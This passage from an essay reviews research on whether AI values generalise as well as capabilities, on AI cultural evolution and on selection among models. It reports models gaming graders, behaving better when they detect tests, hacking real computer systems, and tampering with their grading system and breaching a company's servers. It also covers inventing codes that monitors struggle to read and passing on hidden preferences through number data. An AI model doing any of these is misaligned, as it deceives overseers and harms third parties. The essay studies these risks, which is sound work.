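Højmark's results make the improvement in chats less reassuring. Both teams studied OpenAI models that went through reinforcement learning for capabilities without safety training. Korbak and colleagues saw better scores on most of their chat tests of alignment, while Højmark's team saw a growing tendency to do whatever the grader seemed to want. The same model could show both, because a model that guesses what graders want would also do well on tests of good behaviour. Korbak and colleagues didn't test for this, so it remains only a possibility.

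Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, and that the models continued to improve. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if they had put the same effort into training the models to write code. In a later project, described in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, and succeeded with all ten without making the models less capable. However, Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't test whether these gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the test most relevant to the argument from evolution.

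### Capabilities are easier to test

None of these studies measures capabilities and values on a common scale, and it isn't obvious how one could. A model that solves 80 per cent of new programming problems and behaves well in 97 per cent of new dilemmas hasn't shown that its values generalise better than its skills, because whoever writes each test decides how hard it is. The same failure rate can also matter more for values than for skills. A coding assistant that fails one task in a hundred is still very useful, but one that blackmails someone in one dilemma in a hundred isn't safe to leave unsupervised.

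People who work closely with current models don't find the models' values reliable. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside models. In its *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov's results, which came from trying many kinds of training and identifying the few that worked unusually well. In that work, training on ordinary examples of good behaviour had reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent.

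Events outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions, after a mistake in setting up a cybersecurity test gave them access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to the company's own security practices, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were able to hack real targets, and their restraint did not stop them. However, they were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

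Values are also harder to test than capabilities because a model may notice that it is being tested. Noticing this won't enable it to solve a difficult equation, but it can lead it to behave better. A good score on a test of values may therefore show only how a model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. Researchers can sometimes detect this awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey notes that newer Claude models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

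## Could AI systems go through a cultural take-off of their own?

If a single training run corresponds to one person's life, the closest parallel to human culture is a population of AI systems that learn from one another by reading each other's notes, talking, or training on each other's output. If such a population kept building on its own results, its abilities could grow far beyond what its developers had trained or tested, even if no single training run produced a large jump in ability.

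### Three requirements for open-ended progress

Steven Byrnes argues that open-ended progress requires people or machines to generate ideas and pass them on, select the ones that work, and keep building on those. They can select ideas using new evidence, such as the result of an experiment, or using what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits what they already know. Natural selection relies on evidence alone, but it needs an enormous amount of trial and error.

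Byrnes set this out when OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was new, and he thought that public models barely had the combination. They could often tell that an idea was wrong, but they lost the correction when the conversation ended. A scientist, by contrast, remembers the mistake, and the next edition of the textbook leaves it out.

The systems of late 2026 meet the first requirement. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions that in September 2026 OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Selection is strong in mathematics and programming, where software can check a proof or test a program, so a team of agents can discard bad ideas without asking anyone. It is weaker in fields without quick tests, such as law, where a model has to rely on its own judgment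 or a person's.

Accumulation works in two ways. Agents can leave notes and code for later agents to read, which is quick but doesn't change the models' weights. Developers can also train new models on the output of older ones, or use older models to help design new ones. This is slower, but it changes the new model's knowledge, and perhaps its values, before it reads any notes. People still decide what goes into each new model, so AI systems don't run this process on their own.

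### The pace at Anthropic

The best evidence of how fast such a loop runs is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

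METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't account for the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. On those figures, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where selection is easiest. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning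 threshold.

Pope expected AI-assisted AI research to produce smaller jumps than culture gave humans, because developers have no comparable waste of learning to recover. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … ≈ 11 per cent

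as much as the newest, so reusing all that work would add little.

The pace so far fits Pope's expectation. A doubling is much smaller than the 300-fold difference in Perreault's study of human expansion (more than eight doublings) or Pope's estimate of a 100,000-fold difference (nearly 17). But the assessment covers only about a year of faster progress, and human culture also started slowly.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how quickly further improvements become harder. Suppose the pace doubles after 12 months of progress. If the next doubling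 requires the same amount of progress, it takes six months at the new pace, the one after that takes three, and all the doublings fit into two years. If each doubling requires twice as much progress as the last, each one takes 12 months.

Pope also expected safety methods to keep working through such a rise. Pope compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capabilities and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs, only problems that ordinary engineering could fix. Byrnes objects to measuring an AI system's progress by its data and computing power, because this ignores discernment. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and a system with excellent judgement might learn a great deal from papers already published but badly analysed.

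### What passes between models

A fast loop would be less worrying if good values spread through it along with new skills. Human teachers passed on both at once. Several experiments now track what AI systems pass on to one another.

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at the Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world that starts with 20 language-model agents. In the standard version, food is scarce, and agents can talk, share or steal energy, and have offspring. They live for at most 100 time steps, but they can leave written notes that remain after they die and that other agents can read, edit or destroy.

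The agents built on older notes. The researchers used another language model to trace which notes drew on which, and the longest chain in a run averaged 175 steps in the standard version and 102 when food was plentiful and agents had longer memories. Chains stayed short when agents could write notes but not read them. When told to be creative, agents wrote more but neglected food, and their populations died out after an average of 108 time steps, compared with 1,671 in the standard version.

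These notes passed on information and norms, such as where to find food and how to share energy. In one run, orders to report to a "command hub" led to manifestos for independence, followed by a note threatening to destroy unauthorised collaboration. It is less clear that the agents became more skilful. Only about one note in 250 was even moderately novel, and populations that couldn't read notes survived longer, averaging 2,251 time steps, probably because they had less to process. The experiment doesn't show that culture changed what the agents valued, because the underlying model never changed and agents inherited their personalities through a rule built into the simulation.

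*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could pass on a language they had invented. Two agents had to treat a sick alien. One saw the symptoms and the other knew the remedies, and in the hardest version they could exchange only 150 characters per round. When they could also discuss their methods between rounds, agents running on GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 often developed codes that outsiders would struggle to read. For example, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

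The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and they asked their partners about codes they didn't understand. Some languages were much easier to pick up than others. The share of successful rounds rose from 85 to 97 per cent after the replacement in one pair, but fell from 94 to 55 per cent in another. Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model that never developed a language of its own, could partly learn one from Sonnet 4.6.

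The newcomers acquired a skill and a set of conventions, but the experiment didn't test values. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. That seems right, but they replaced an agent only once in each run, so they didn't test whether a language keeps improving from one generation to the next.

Conventions can also arise without any discussion. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a game in random pairs. Both players named a letter and gained points if the letters matched. The instructions didn't mention a wider group, but the whole population soon settled on one letter. When the choice was between Q and M, new Llama 3.1 agents showed no clear preference, picking M 51 per cent of the time. By their third game they picked it 56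 per cent of the time, and with further play the group came to strongly prefer M.

Agents that always used the other letter could sometimes overturn the convention, though the share of the population needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. These conventions are norms only in a very weak sense, since the agents followed them for points and nothing suggests that they cared about the letter itself. But testing one agent at a time would not have revealed which letter the group came to prefer.

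Those agents' weights stayed fixed too. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of small neural networks that adjusted their weights after every exchange, partly by imitating the speaker. These networks also converged on shared words, and the more a population agreed on its words, the easier its language was to learn. Here too, the networks passed on conventions and the skill of using them, but not values.

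Cloud and colleagues came nearer to transmitting a value in 2025, in an experiment that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes developed a preference for cats too. The preference is trivial, but it entered the second model's weights, and anyone checking the training data would have seen only numbers. The 2026 paper treats the effect as a by-product of LoRA, a method of retraining a model by adjusting a small set of added weights. If so, the risk depends on the training method and may not arise every time one model learns from another.

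### Selection among AI systems

Who does the selecting also affects which traits spread. AI models vary, descend from earlier models and succeed or fail in the market. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, concludes that natural selection will tend to make them selfish. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, replies that only blind selection tends to do this. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, so most dogs are friendly, and companies likewise decide which models to develop and release. Boudry agrees that superintelligent systems competing for survival without such control could become dangerous.

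But as Darwin remarked in a passage that Boudry quotes, human breeders can select only for what they can see. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates what happens when harmful traits look good. Each simulated AI holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two scores, one for how well it does in an alignment test and one for how much good it really does. Models that do better in the test leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm, whether or not any model intends to deceive. In the simplest version, with a correlation of ρ between the two scores, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

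1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

This is 25 per cent if the test has no relation to real value and about 10 per cent if ρ is 0.8.

With a useless test, selection raised the share to about 35 per cent. With a correlation of 0.8, the results still varied between runs, and some deceptive beliefs became universal. Stronger selection mainly made populations settle faster and had little effect on where they ended up. In the most elaborate version, deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when evaluators improved, the test kept changing and new beliefs could enter by mutation.

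These results depend on the strong assumptions that a belief's scores never change, that its effects don't depend on the model's other beliefs, and that nobody withdraws a model because it did harm after release. Real developers hear about some failures from users, which gives them a second test. But nobody knows the correlation for real alignment tests, and the simulation can't show what it is.

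Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could favour helping people even when helping takes resources. In their model, an aligned copy of an AI uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed copy uses everything to replicate itself. Copies in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit them all. Humans then restore some of the copies, and if humans favour the ones that helped, alignment acts as insurance against such failures.

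Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that in a normal period each self-directed copy leaves three successors and each aligned copy leaves one. In a period with a shared failure, only a fifth of the self-directed copies survive, but humans restore all the aligned ones. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, one period of each kind multiplies its size by

(3 − 2f)(0.2 + 0.8f).

A fully self-directed lineage shrinks to 0.6 times its size, a fully aligned one stays the same size, and one that is 62.5 per cent aligned grows to about 1.2 times its size. More self-directed copies would survive if humans restored some by mistake or if the copies could restore themselves. Once 60 per cent of them survive, the fastest-growing lineage has no aligned copies.

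Lo and Zhao derive two similar thresholds. Humans must target their help accurately enough, and AI systems must remain dependent enough on it. Both conditions can weaken. An AI lineage can gain by investing in its own repair, and a growing AI population spreads human help more thinly. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so people who skip the checking may do better. Even when selection favours some alignment, that level of alignment may be too low for humans to survive.

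Strong penalties don't reliably solve the problem, because they can favour systems that only look compliant or that evade control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

The model assumes that behaviour passes faithfully from one generation of copies to the next and that lineages differ in how fast they grow. It isn't a forecast. It concerns behaviour, not values, so a system that helps people because it cares about them and one that helps only to get restored count as equally aligned. The difference would matter once a system no longer needed human help.

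### Selectors, speed and legibility

AI companies largely control which models they train and release, whereas no one controls human culture as a whole. Boudry's comparison with domestication therefore fits the changes from one model to the next reasonably well. It fits less well for changes within a running team of agents, as in *TerraLingua*, where nobody chose which manifestos the agents would copy.

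Developers can also act much faster than natural selection, but agents can change quickly too. The pairs that treated the alien had 15 rounds to invent their codes. If the pace of AI research doubles, developers will have half as long to examine each advance, unless AI speeds up the examination equally.

People can record, edit or delete anything AI agents write to each other. This helps most when the agents write in plain language, as they mostly did in *TerraLingua*. Invented codes are harder to monitor, although someone with enough examples could learn them as the newcomers did. A reader may find nothing in lists of numbers like those in Cloud's experiment. Developers could still discard the data and return to an earlier model, which no society can do with a custom, but they would first have to notice that the model's preferences had changed.
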